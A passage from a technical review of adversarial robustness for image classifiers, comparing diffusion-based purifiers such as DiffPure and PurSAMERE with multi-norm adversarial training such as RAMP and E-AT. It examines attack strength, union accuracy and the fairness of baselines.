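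The versions with attack data barely changed under full gradients. TARO with AAOpt scored 87.5%, 16 points above clean-trained TARO, and this gap is the paper's best evidence for using attack data. The test used only 128 images, but the standard error on clean-trained TARO's score, about four points, is too small to explain the gap. However, AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD+EOT against DiffPure, so a stronger attack might lower all of these scores. Wesego and Rooshenas did not run the full-gradient test on the regularised version, so it is unknown whether it would have matched the versions with attack data or fallen as far as clean-trained TARO.

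The comparison is less informative about unseen attacks, because Wesego and Rooshenas don't specify which norm they used to train AAOpt's second model. Its L2 score therefore can't count as evidence that learning from one kind of attack transfers to another.

The regularised version did not train on any attacks, but its settings depend on them. Wesego and Rooshenas list as a limitation that users must choose γ and the regularisation carefully for each threat model. Without the regulariser, the best γ they tried was 1.5 for L-infinity and 2 for L2. With it, 1.5 was best for both. They found these values by measuring accuracy under the same attacks, so those attacks were not unseen in the stricter sense.

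### What attack training gives up

The argument from construction no longer applies once attacks enter the training. ADBM's training uses a particular norm, budget, search method and classifier, and any of these could prepare it better for some attacks than for others. Its generality therefore has to be measured, as it does for an adversarially trained classifier. Huang and colleagues themselves say that DBLP's access to the classifier makes it comparable to adversarial training.

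Some of the benefit depends on which classifier the purifier was trained with. Li and colleagues trained ADBM with attacks on a WideResNet, then used it to protect a vision transformer, a very different type of classifier. Average accuracy over the three norms was 39.5% with DiffPure, 43.2% with this ADBM, and 45.1% with an ADBM trained with attacks on the transformer itself, so about two-thirds of the improvement carried over. Dou and colleagues trained MaskDiT with attacks on one WideResNet and moved it to a larger one, where it scored 58.4% under L-infinity attacks. A version trained for the larger classifier scored 63.9%.

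Training a purifier on L-infinity attacks has not yet made it clearly worse against other kinds of attack. Li and colleagues ran four black-box attacks on ImageNet-100 that they classify as going beyond norm budgets, and ADBM scored between 0.5 and 4.3 points higher than DiffPure on each. But a black-box attacker, unlike an adaptive one, does not search for weaknesses that the training may have introduced.

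A more direct test would train copies of the same purifier, each on a different kind of attack, and run adaptive attacks of every kind on each copy. If the choice of training attack made little difference, that would be strong evidence that purifiers learn something general from attacks. ADBM, DBLP and the attack-trained versions of AMRM-Pure all learned from L-infinity attacks alone, so their results can't show whether that choice matters.

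## Whether robustness across norms survives stronger attacks

In Nie and colleagues' three-attack test, DiffPure scored almost the same under L-infinity (70.0%) as under L2 (70.9%). Both figures came from AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. Attacks with better gradients have since lowered the L-infinity score much more than the L2 score, so the purifier does resist attacks under different norms, but unevenly.

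### L-infinity fell while L2 held

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure under both norms using their shortened surrogate, with a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. At L-infinity 8/255, switching from AutoAttack to PGD+EOT cut DiffPure's accuracy from 63.6% to 46.8%. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the same switch cut it only from 81.7% to 79.5%. The accuracy of Yoon and colleagues' purifier also fell more under L-infinity, from 59.5% to 33.5%, than under L2, from 79.6% to 73.3%.

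The table compares these purifiers with classifiers trained on the same norm as the attack. It uses each defence's lowest score, which comes from AutoAttack for the classifiers and from PGD+EOT for the purifiers.

| Defence | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on the same norm (three classifiers each) | 61.0–63.4% | 77.2–78.8% |
| DiffPure | 46.8% | 79.5% |
| Yoon and colleagues' purifier | 33.5% | 73.3% |
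| Eight-round purifier | 55.8% | 83.6% |

DiffPure is 14 to 17 points behind the specialists under L-infinity and about level with them under L2. The results are much the same with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. Lee and Kim write that purifiers do worse than adversarial training under both norms, but under L2 that is true only of the PGD scores, where the specialists get 84% to 86%. AutoAttack finds more of the specialists' mistakes, so it estimates their robustness better.

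DiffPure used a lower t* for L2 than for L-infinity, but Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier used one setting for both. It adds and removes a little noise six times, then a larger amount twice, and takes a vote over ten runs. With that setting, it beat the models specialized for L2 by about five points and trailed those specialized for L-infinity by five to eight.

Its scores may be too high, though. The attack computed gradients through a shortened copy of the defence, with three rounds instead of eight. Lee and Kim tried six shortened copies under L-infinity, and the resulting accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 62.7%, so a copy they didn't try might have lowered it further. They also chose the defence's schedule by searching for the one with the highest accuracy under attack.

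### Three norms with exact gradients

In the broadest test, Li and colleagues attacked DiffPure under L-infinity, L1 and L2 with their exact-gradient PGD+EOT, keeping the purifier's settings the same for all three norms. For comparison, they ran AutoAttack on classifiers trained only on L-infinity attacks. The L-infinity, L1 and L2 budgets were 8/255, 12 and 1 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 4/255, 75 and 2 on the larger images of ImageNet-100.

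| Dataset and defence | Clean images | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 88.5–93.3% | 64.3–70.7% | 8.3–12.1% | 27.6–32.3% |
| SVHN, DiffPure | 93.9% | 39.7% | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 93.0–95.6% | 52.7–64.0% | 0.0–0.2% | 3.3–6.8% |
| ImageNet-100, DiffPure | 77.3% | 22.2% | 55.5% | 58.4% |
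| ImageNet-100, adversarial training | 78.8–79.5% | 47.2–50.3% | 3.6–3.9% | 23.8–25.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure is at least 22 points less accurate than its rivals under L-infinity attacks, which they were trained on, but at least 32 points more accurate under L1 and at least 28 under L2. These leads are far too large to come from the choice of test images. The central claim for clean-trained purifiers therefore still holds in a weaker form. DiffPure keeps useful accuracy under norms where a classifier trained on L-infinity attacks has little or none.

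DiffPure's apparent balance between L-infinity and L2 robustness disappeared under a stronger attack. Li and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on DiffPure with exact gradients, and it scored 62.7% under L-infinity, 53.9% under L1 and 63.9% under L2. PGD+EOT lowered those scores by 20.5, 9.6 and 3.1 points, respectively. The similar L-infinity and L2 scores in the original DiffPure paper were probably due in large part to an attack that was especially weak under L-infinity.

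Like the L-infinity scores, the L1 and L2 scores do not seem to depend on a long denoising chain. Li and colleagues used five denoising steps in their main experiments. With a single step, DiffPure scored 43.0% under L-infinity, 45.2% under L1 and 59.6% under L2, all within about a point of the five-step results.

The classifier behind the purifier matters more. When a vision transformer replaced the WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure scored 25.0%, 41.8% and 51.6%. Its L-infinity score fell by 17 points with the same purifier.

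Li and colleagues average accuracy over the three norms, which gives DiffPure 49.1% on CIFAR-10 and the trained classifiers 33.9% to 36.2%. Union accuracy is the better measure if the attacker can choose the norm. DiffPure's union accuracy can't exceed 42.2%, its L-infinity score, and none of the trained classifiers can exceed 12.1%. DiffPure very likely still does better, but its union accuracy could be well below 42.2%.

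### Doubts about the L2 scores

Several groups agree on DiffPure's L-infinity accuracy to within a few points, but there is less agreement about L2. At an L2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure's accuracy was 78.6% under Nie and colleagues' original attack and 79.5% under Lee and Kim's supposedly stronger attack, which therefore did no better. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured 75.8% with a shorter PGD+EOT attack on a version of DiffPure that adds slightly more noise.

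*DiffAttack* reports a much lower 64.1% with the same type of classifier. Its scores for DiffPure are all exact multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each test used only about 64 images. The standard error would then be six points. Even so, chance probably does not explain the whole 15-point gap between this result and Lee and Kim's.

That figure is also hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' 60.8% at a budget of 1, because doubling the budget should lower robust accuracy by more than three points. In *DiffAttack*'s own L-infinity tests, going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered it by 25 points. Either the small sample happened to contain unusually vulnerable images, or Li and colleagues' L2 attack was too weak.

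Their step sizes make it quite possible that the L2 attack was weak. PGD moves the image a fixed distance at each step, and under L2 they used 200 steps of 0.005. Those add up to 1.0, the full CIFAR-10 budget, so an attack starting from the clean image reaches the edge of the budget only if every step points the same way, which won't happen when the gradient is noisy. By contrast, the 200 steps add up to 45 times the budget under L-infinity and eight times under L1.

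The problem would be worse on ImageNet-100 if Li and colleagues kept the same step sizes, and they list no separate ones for that dataset. The L2 attack could then cover at most half of its budget of 2, and the L1 attack could move at most 100 against a budget of 75. DiffPure's 58.4% and 55.5% would therefore be weak evidence of its accuracy at the full budgets. A random starting point would help the attacker somewhat, but probably not enough.

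Other attacks offer some reassurance for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack adjusts its own step size, so it doesn't share this limit, and it left DiffPure at 63.9% accuracy under L2. C&W and DeepFool, which use optimisation to search for small harmful changes, left it at 74.8% and 78.3%. But AutoAttack overstated DiffPure's accuracy by more than 20 points under L-infinity, and C&W and DeepFool may also work poorly against a random defence. Rerunning the L2 attack with larger steps would take little effort, and until someone does, 60.8% is best read as a loose upper limit.

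### Longer changes do more damage

The likeliest reason L-infinity would be the hardest norm for a clean-trained purifier is that its usual budget allows larger changes, measured in L2, than the usual budgets for other norms. An attack's L2 length determines how much of it survives DiffPure's noise.

The table gives the L2 length that each budget allows and the accuracy DiffPure lost relative to clean images. A change of a given L1 size can have almost any L2 length up to a maximum, depending on how many values it is spread over. Li and colleagues' L1 attack changes about 5% of the values at each step, so the table shows both the maximum and the L2 length of a change spread evenly over that many values.

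| Dataset and budget | L2 length | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | up to 1.74 | 50.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, L1 12 | 0.97 over 5% of values; at most 3.46 | 48.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 1 | up to 1 | 31.7 points |
| ImageNet-100, L-infinity 4/255 | up to 6.1 | 55.1 points |
| ImageNet-100, L1 75 | 0.86 over 5% of values; at most 8.7 | 21.8 points |
| ImageNet-100, L2 2 | up to 2 | 18.9 points |

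DiffPure's L-infinity and L2 scores differ more on the dataset where the two budgets differ more in length. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity budget allows changes 1.7 times as long as the L2 budget does, and the scores differ by 19 points. On ImageNet-100, it allows changes three times as long, and the scores differ by 36 points. But lengths are comparable only within a dataset. Large photographs are farther apart in L2 distance than small ones, so a change of length 2 is relatively smaller on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10.

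The ImageNet-100 attacks may have fallen short of their budgets. Liu and colleagues' experiments are a useful check because their attack steps added up to four times the L2 budget and five times the L-infinity budget. They tested a purifier like DiffPure but with a smaller diffusion network. On CIFAR-10 it lost 39 points under L-infinity and 17 under L2. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels, it lost 45 of its 57 points under L-infinity but only 10 under L2. Liu and colleagues give the budgets as 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. With four times as many pixels, a fixed L-infinity budget allows changes of twice the L2 length, while a fixed L2 budget allows the same length as before. The explanation therefore predicts a wider gap between the two norms on Tiny-ImageNet, which is what they found.

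The L1 result is harder to judge. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure does nearly as badly under L1 attacks as under L-infinity attacks. That would make sense if the attack concentrated its budget on about 48 values, which gives an L2 length of 1.74. If it spread the budget over 5% of the values, the change would be no longer than the L2 budget allows. Nobody has published the lengths of the successful attacks. The explanation is consistent with the L1 score but does not predict it.

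Tiny-ImageNet offers a little more support. Li and colleagues used the same L1 and L2 budgets as on CIFAR-10, but Tiny-ImageNet images have four times as many values. An L1 budget spread evenly over 5% of those values therefore produces a change with half the L2 norm it would have on CIFAR-10. ADBM, their attack-trained purifier, scored higher under L1 (46.0%) than under L2 (38.1%) on Tiny-ImageNet, whereas on CIFAR-10 it scored higher under L2.

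The L-infinity budget isn't harder for every defence. Classifiers adversarially trained on L-infinity attacks do much better at L-infinity 8/255 than at L2 1, even though the L2 changes are shorter. These classifiers learn to resist the particular changes in their training, whereas a purifier's resistance depends more on how far the attacker can move the image. Purifiers do generalise across norms in this sense, but that gives little reassurance about changes that are very long in L2 and still hard to notice.

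### Purifiers that fail under every norm

DiffPure's breadth is not common to all purifiers. Li and colleagues ran their three attacks on five others on CIFAR-10.

| Purifier | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| DiffPure with Langevin steps | 43.8% | 39.8% | 55.5% | 46.4% |
| Yoon and colleagues' purifier | 37.7% | 36.9% | 57.8% | 44.1% |
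| Guided DiffPure | 22.1% | 28.7% | 35.7% | 28.8% |
| ScoreOpt | 13.3% | 10.9% | 28.9% | 17.7% |
| Shi and colleagues' purifier | 4.6% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 6.8% |

Langevin steps are extra rounds of small, noisy moves towards more probable images. ScoreOpt optimises the image directly to make it more probable under a diffusion model. Shi and colleagues' 2021 purifier uses self-supervised learning and no diffusion model.

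Guided DiffPure, ScoreOpt and Shi and colleagues' purifier all have lower averages than the classifiers trained on L-infinity attacks, which averaged at least 33.9%. Guided DiffPure and ScoreOpt use diffusion models trained on clean data, as DiffPure does, so their low averages suggest that clean training is not enough to make a defence general. Shi and colleagues' purifier performs more evenly across the three norms than DiffPure, but only because it resists none of them.

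Robustness depends heavily on the sampling procedure, including whether it uses guidance, which pulls the output back towards the incoming image. Lee and Kim measured L-infinity accuracy of 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with guidance based on squared pixel differences, and 6.9% with guidance based on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. Guidance therefore seems to preserve the attack along with the image.

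A shorter attack would have hidden this weakness. Liu and colleagues used 20 steps and 10 draws, where Lee and Kim had used 200 and 20, and measured 40.8%, 41.0% and 38.2% for the same three versions. Their L2 scores at a budget of 0.5 were also close together, at 69% to 70%. Differences in how the two groups computed gradients may also have contributed. Either way, a purifier can score well under two norms because both tests used the same weak attack.

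### PurSAMERE's balanced scores

The most balanced recent results come from a purifier with no randomness. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.9% under L-infinity, 66.9% under L1 and 63.9% under L2 on CIFAR-10, at the same budgets Li and colleagues used.

They designed it in response to an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who turned a random defence into a fixed function by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. Under L-infinity, a purifier with random noise in both the forward and reverse process kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the forward noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew both. A version with a deterministic reverse process lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise. Liu and colleagues concluded that diffusion purifiers mainly evade attacks through randomness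 and remove them rather poorly.

That attacker is stronger than most real ones, since a defender can usually keep the random draws secret. Still, a purifier that stayed robust without randomness would be valuable because it would give an image the same label every time, so an attacker would gain nothing by resubmitting it.

PurSAMERE searches near the incoming image for one that a diffusion model can reconstruct well after noise. The quantity it minimises is

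R(x; σ) = average of ‖ξ + σ · s(x + σξ)‖²

where ξ is random noise, σ is its size and s is the model's estimated score. If the model predicts the added noise perfectly, the two terms cancel and R is zero. For small σ, Hoang and colleagues show that

R(x; σ) ≈ d + σ² · (‖s(x)‖² + 2 · trace of ∇s(x))

where d is the number of values in the image. The first term in the brackets is smallest where the score is zero, which is true at peaks of the probability but also at valleys and saddle points. The second is lower where the probability curves downwards, which favours peaks. So minimising R moves the image towards a nearby peak.

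The search takes 232 steps, with σ shrinking from 50 to 0.01. Each step moves the image a short way in the direction that makes R worse, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original position. This favours broad minima over narrow ones, which might only result from errors in the learned score. Fixed noise samples make the search deterministic.

However, the attack on it was weak. Hoang and colleagues used BPDA, reasoning that the purifier isn't readily differentiable because it clips values and optimises repeatedly. Such approximations can be very misleading for purifiers that optimise the image, as CLIPure's collapse under a corrected gradient showed. They also lengthened the L-infinity attack from 20 steps to 200, which lowered accuracy by only about a point, but extra steps can't correct a poor gradient.

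The comparison in the paper is also misleading. It lists DiffPure at 42.2%, 44.3% and 60.8% under a heading for BPDA with 20 draws. Those are Li and colleagues' results for PGD+EOT with exact gradients. When Li and colleagues did run BPDA on DiffPure, it scored 81.4% under L-infinity, well above PurSAMERE's 67.9%. (The same table gives ADBM 53.5% under L1, which is its average over the three norms. Its L1 score was 49.6%.)

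Two further choices complicate the comparison with DiffPure. Hoang and colleagues trained PurSAMERE's classifier on purified images as well as clean ones, an advantage DiffPure's classifier did not have. They also capped the distance the purifier may move an image at two to three times the attacker's L2 budget. Raising the cap from two to three times the budget increased accuracy under the 20-step L-infinity attack from 48.2% to 69.1%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 85.7%. The purifier's training used no attacks, but the cap depends on how large an attack the defender expects.

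PurSAMERE's similar robustness across three norms therefore shows that one approximate attack works about equally badly in each. An attack that differentiates through the 232 steps would take a lot of compute, but it would need only one gradient per step because there are no random draws to average over.

### Several norms with repeated attempts

Li et al. averaged accuracy over three runs, which doesn't show how many images fail in at least one run. Wang et al. and Kassis et al. counted repeated attempts, but the ten-draw scores that exposed DiffPure's weakness are for L-infinity at 8/255. No published test appears to combine repeated attempts with all three norms.

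Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure labelled only 76.6% of untouched images correctly on all ten draws. An attacker can always submit the image unchanged, so at that noise level DiffPure's accuracy against ten attempts cannot exceed 76.6% under any norm. Lee and Kim's L2 score of 79.5% is above this limit, although the lower t* they used for L2 would raise the limit slightly.

At an L2 budget of 1, a single-draw score of 60.8% could mean anything from 0.7% to 60.8% robustness against ten attempts. It would be 0.7% if every image were equally likely to fail on each attempt, and 60.8% if some images always failed and the rest never did. Under L-infinity, Wang and colleagues found that many images were vulnerable only some of the time. Measuring how many images fail sometimes and how many fail every time under L1 and L2 would show how much of DiffPure's advantage in those norms remains against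 an attacker who can try again.

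## Whether the comparison with adversarial training was fair

DiffPure's large leads under L1 and L2 attacks come from comparisons with classifiers trained only on L-infinity attacks. Li and colleagues chose these classifiers so that L1 and L2 attacks would be new to them as well as to the purifier. This is a reasonable test of whether a purifier generalises better than training on one norm, and DiffPure does. But a developer who expected attacks under several norms wouldn't train on only one. Nie and colleagues also left out classifiers trained on several norms at once, which had existed since 2019, though they did include perceptual adversarial training among their baselines.

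### Why one norm gives little protection against another

A linear classifier shows the problem. Suppose it gives each colour value xᵢ a weight wᵢ and decides by the sign of Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. The most an attacker can shift this score is

- ε · Σ|wᵢ| under L-infinity, by moving every value against its weight
- ε · max|wᵢ| under L1, by spending the whole budget where the weight is largest

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 values, and the absolute weights add up to 1. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 can then shift the score by 0.031, however the weights are distributed. An L1 attack with a budget of 12 can shift it by only 0.004 if the weight is spread evenly, but by 1 if a single value carries all the weight, because the attacker can move that value across its full range. Training on L-infinity attacks therefore doesn't push the classifier toward an even spread. Training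 on L1 attacks limits the largest weight, but an attacker who changes every value slightly can still produce many small shifts that add up.

Neural networks show the same pattern, even though they are not linear. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained a small network, ResNet-18, on one norm at a time. The version trained on L-infinity attacks kept 48.1% accuracy under L-infinity and 6.3% under L1. The version trained on L1 attacks kept 59.5% under L1 and 22.1% under L-infinity.

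### Training on several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two remedies in 2019. Both run an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 attack on every training image. MAX trains on whichever attacked image the classifier gets most wrong, which targets union accuracy directly, while AVG trains on all three. Either takes about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. In 2020, Maini and colleagues proposed MSD, which combines the norms inside a single attack. At each step, it computes one gradient, uses it to try a step for each norm, and keeps the most harmful of the three. A later method, SAT, picks one norm at random for each batch of images.

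Croce and Hein's own method, E-AT, trains on L1 and L-infinity attacks but not L2. It alternates between the two, using more often the norm on which the classifier currently makes more mistakes. It leaves out L2 because of an argument about linear classifiers, which have a flat boundary between classes. If no change within the L1 or L-infinity budget crosses that boundary, no weighted average of two such changes crosses it either. At the usual budgets, those averages include every change with an L2 length up to about √(ε₁ · ε∞) = 0.61, which is more than the common L2 budget of 0.5. An epoch of E-AT (one pass through the training images) took 160 seconds, compared with 151 for training on L-infinity alone and 466 for MAX.

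Jiang and Singh (2024) observed in *RAMP* that a classifier trained on L-infinity attacks quickly loses its robustness to them when it is then trained on L1 attacks. Their method trains on the worse of the two attacked images, as MAX does, and adds a penalty when the classifier's predictions for the two differ. The penalty applies only to images on which the classifier withstands the first attack, so that it extends existing robustness to the second norm. RAMP also mixes in the parts of ordinary training on clean images that do not conflict with the adversarial training.

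The table shows ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 38.0% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 48.8% | 22.1% |
| SAT | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% |
| AVG | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 40.1% |
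| MAX | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 53.4% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 53.4% | 44.6% |

Each multi-norm method roughly doubles the union accuracy of the best single-norm classifier. The differences among these methods are small, and RAMP's lead over MAX is within the variation between training runs.

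The methods can also be used to fine-tune a classifier that is already trained. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a WideResNet-70-16, which Gowal and colleagues had trained on L-infinity attacks in 2020, with E-AT for three epochs. Its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its L-infinity accuracy fell by 11 points to 54.3%. With RAMP, the same classifier reached a union accuracy of 53.3%. The original classifier appears to be one of those that Li and colleagues compared with DiffPure, since they credit the same work and report nearly the same L-infinity and L1 scores. A few hours of extra training would have made it a far stronger baseline.

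The most recent improvement is modest. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on correlations between the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's method. This increased ResNet-18's union accuracy from 37.1% to 37.5% with the L2 budget raised to 1.5, and from 59.1% to 59.9% with an L2 budget of 0.5 and an easier L-infinity budget of 2/255. *S2O* gives no multi-norm results for larger networks, so RAMP's 53.3% remains the best result at the usual budgets.

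### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is the trained rival closest to a purifier in spirit, because it also tries to do without a list of attack types. It limits the attacker by LPIPS, the estimated visual difference between two images. This is ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖, where φ(x) is the list of a network's normalised activations for the image x. To attack x, the strongest method that Laidlaw and colleagues propose searches for an image x′ that maximises

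M(x′) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ − ε)

M is the classifier's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the right one. The second term is zero while x′ stays within the perceptual limit ε and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial image within the limit. PAT trains the classifier on images from a faster version of this attack.

On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues measured union accuracy over L-infinity, L2, spatial, recolouring and JPEG attacks. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) scored 32.5% without training on any of them, compared with 12.3% for training on L2 attacks and 0.5% for training on L-infinity attacks. But when the attacker used the perceptual search itself, even the most robust classifier they studied fell to 2.4%.

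Croce and Hein later compared PAT with multi-norm training (E-AT) on eight CIFAR-10 attacks that neither had trained on, including small patches, altered borders, artificial fog and elastic distortion. E-AT classified 15.9% of images correctly under all eight attacks, compared with 8.0% for PAT and 2.0% for L-infinity training. PAT used a different network, which may explain part of the gap. Still, training on a short list of norms protected against attacks outside that list at least as well as a method designed for unseen attacks.

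DiffPure does better than PAT on the ordinary norms. Against attacks using exact gradients, it kept 42.2% accuracy under L-infinity and 60.8% at an L2 budget of 1, while PAT-self kept 30.2% and 34.9% under AutoAttack. The networks again differ, but DiffPure is ahead even after the stronger attacks.

### Averages and union accuracy

Li and colleagues rank defences by their average accuracy over three norms, which rewards robustness to one norm even when an attacker could choose another. In the table above, training on L1 attacks alone gives an average accuracy of 48.8%, but less than half that share of images survives all three attacks. Averaging can also reverse a ranking, as AVG scores 0.4 points higher than MAX on average accuracy but 3.9 points lower on union accuracy.

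Average accuracy and union accuracy are easy to mix up. Jiang and Singh list one L-infinity classifier with a union accuracy of 38.5%, although its L1 accuracy is only 7.7%. In Croce and Hein's original table, 38.5% is the classifier's average accuracy and 7.7% is its union accuracy.

DiffPure scores 42.2% under L-infinity, 44.3% under L1 and 60.8% under L2, an average of 49.1%. But its union accuracy can be at most 42.2%, and it reaches that only if every image that survives the L-infinity attack also survives the other two.

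These scores set no useful lower limit on union accuracy. DiffPure fails on 57.8%, 55.7% and 39.2% of images under the three attacks. These shares add up to 152.7%, so every image could fail at least once, and union accuracy could be zero. DiffPure's clean accuracy of 92.5% doesn't raise that limit. The attacks reduce it by 50.3, 48.2 and 31.7 points, and the total of 130.2 is still more than 92.5.

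A union accuracy of zero is very unlikely in practice, since an image that is easy to attack under one norm tends to be easy to attack under others. If failures among the correctly labelled images were independent, the union accuracy would be about 13%. For the classifiers in the table, the union accuracy is never more than 4.4 points below the lowest single score. DiffPure may well be similar, but its purification is random. A union test purifies each image at least three times, once per attack, and an unlucky draw on any of them counts as a failure.

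### Purifiers beside multi-norm classifiers

No published study appears to have tested a purifier and a multi-norm classifier against the same three attacks, so the nearest substitute is to compare results from separate papers. Jiang and Singh trained some ResNet-18 classifiers for the same budgets that Li and colleagues used, including an L2 budget of 1.

| Defence | Clean images | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Average | Union |
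|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity training, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% | 8.3% | 27.6% | 33.9% | at most 8.3% |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% | 49.1% | at most 42.2% |
| ADBM, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 53.5% | at most 47.7% |
| E-AT, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 41.0% | 52.8% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 40.3% |
| RAMP, ResNet-18 | 81.5% | 46.0% | 48.1% | 46.5% | 46.9% | 44.1% |

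DiffPure has a higher average accuracy than RAMP, but its union accuracy is at least 1.9 points lower. That gap is too small to mean much on its own, because DiffPure's L-infinity score has a standard error of about two points. DiffPure is also 11 points better on clean images and 14 points better under L2. But RAMP got its results with a much smaller classifier and no purifier, so DiffPure's lead of 13 to 15 points in average accuracy over classifiers trained only on L-infinity depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

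RAMP's WideResNet-70-16 is stronger evidence. Jiang and Singh tested it with an L2 budget of 0.5 instead of 1, but this doesn't prevent a direct comparison, because DiffPure's upper limit of 42.2% comes from its L-infinity score, and both groups used 8/255 for that score. RAMP's 53.3% is 11 points above that limit and nearly six above ADBM's. Its clean accuracy is 90.6%, about two points below DiffPure's.

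RAMP used 500,000 extra training images. Without them, its best result, on a WideResNet-34-20, was 46.9%, only about two standard errors above DiffPure's limit. Some other purifiers have higher L-infinity scores. Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier scored 55.8%, so its union accuracy could in principle match RAMP's, but they did not test it under L1. The high scores for PurSAMERE and the attack-trained MaskDiT come from attacks that may have been too weak.

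The evidence on larger photographs is less direct. DiffPure's union accuracy on ImageNet-100 is at most 22.2%, again limited by its accuracy against L-infinity attacks. On the full ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes, RAMP reached 29.1% with a vision transformer and 20.9% with a ResNet-50. RAMP was tested with the same L-infinity and L2 budgets as DiffPure and an L1 budget more than three times larger. Its transformer therefore did better than DiffPure on a harder task, but DiffPure was protecting a ResNet-50, and it is unclear which method does better with that architecture.

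Advocates of purification can object that multi-norm training has an unfair advantage of its own. Nguyen and colleagues point out that adversarially trained classifiers tested on a single norm have usually been trained on that norm, whereas a purifier is independent of it. Multi-norm classifiers have been trained for all the norms in the test, usually at the exact budgets. They can do badly when the test goes beyond what their training covered. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the argument for leaving L2 out of E-AT's training no longer holds, and E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 37.1% for RAMP.

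I think this is a valid objection to using multi-norm classifiers to test a claim about unseen attacks. It matters less to someone choosing a defence, because L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks are all well known and a classifier can be trained on all three.

### Different attacks, small samples and tuning

Li and colleagues attacked the trained classifiers with AutoAttack and the purifiers with PGD+EOT. They argue that AutoAttack is the strongest attack on trained classifiers, while PGD+EOT works better on defences that use randomness. Their own tests support this. Using AutoAttack throughout would have raised DiffPure's L-infinity score by about 20 points, and using PGD throughout would have made the trained classifiers look more robust than they are. In *S2O*, for example, one ResNet-18 scores 53.8% under PGD and 48.6% under AutoAttack.

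So using different attacks on purifiers and trained classifiers was fairer than using the same one. The best practice is to run both attacks on every defence and keep the lower score. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which proposes another diffusion purifier, reports results from both attacks for purifiers and trained classifiers. Evaluation errors probably still favour purifiers, because the attacks on them are newer and harder to get right. Multi-norm classifiers have had the same problem on a smaller scale. Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD, and Croce and Hein's stronger attacks reduced it to 41.4%.

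The choice of budget had a large effect too. The L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16 kept 66.9% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 in Croce and Hein's test, but only 27.6% at a budget of 1 in the test by Li and colleagues. DiffPure scored 79.5% (from Lee and Kim, with a smaller classifier) and 60.8% at those budgets, so its lead was about 13 points at the smaller budget and 33 at the larger. Both budgets are common and valid, but a paper that reports only the larger one makes single-norm training look much more brittle.

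Purifiers are tested on only 512 images because attacking them takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of attacks on image-compression defences that also tested diffusion purifiers, used two data-centre graphics cards for two days to run its one successful attack on a purifier. That attack lowered the paper's estimate of worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. An earlier attempt with approximate gradients had left accuracy at 69%, higher than without the attack.

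The compute needed to evaluate the purifier justifies using a small sample, but it doesn't justify testing the trained classifiers on different images. Li and colleagues' scores for those classifiers do not correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512, so the scores evidently come from another set. Running the classifiers on the same 512 images would take little compute and would remove most of the uncertainty from the choice of images. The difference in images doesn't matter for gaps of 30 points, but it does matter for the close comparisons with multi-norm training.

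Both sides also tuned their defences with the test attacks in mind. Jiang and Singh tried several strengths for RAMP's penalty and picked values that gave good clean and union accuracy. Croce and Hein kept the most robust version from each ResNet-18 training run. Tuning seems to have had little effect on RAMP, since two penalty strengths gave union accuracies of 44.0% and 44.6%.

Purifiers have more to gain from tuning, since setting t* to 0.13 raised DiffPure's L-infinity accuracy to 47.9%. Li and colleagues used 0.10 in their main comparison, so they did not tune DiffPure to maximize its L-infinity accuracy. Even with the higher score, its union accuracy would be at least five points below that of RAMP's largest classifier.

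### What purifiers still offer

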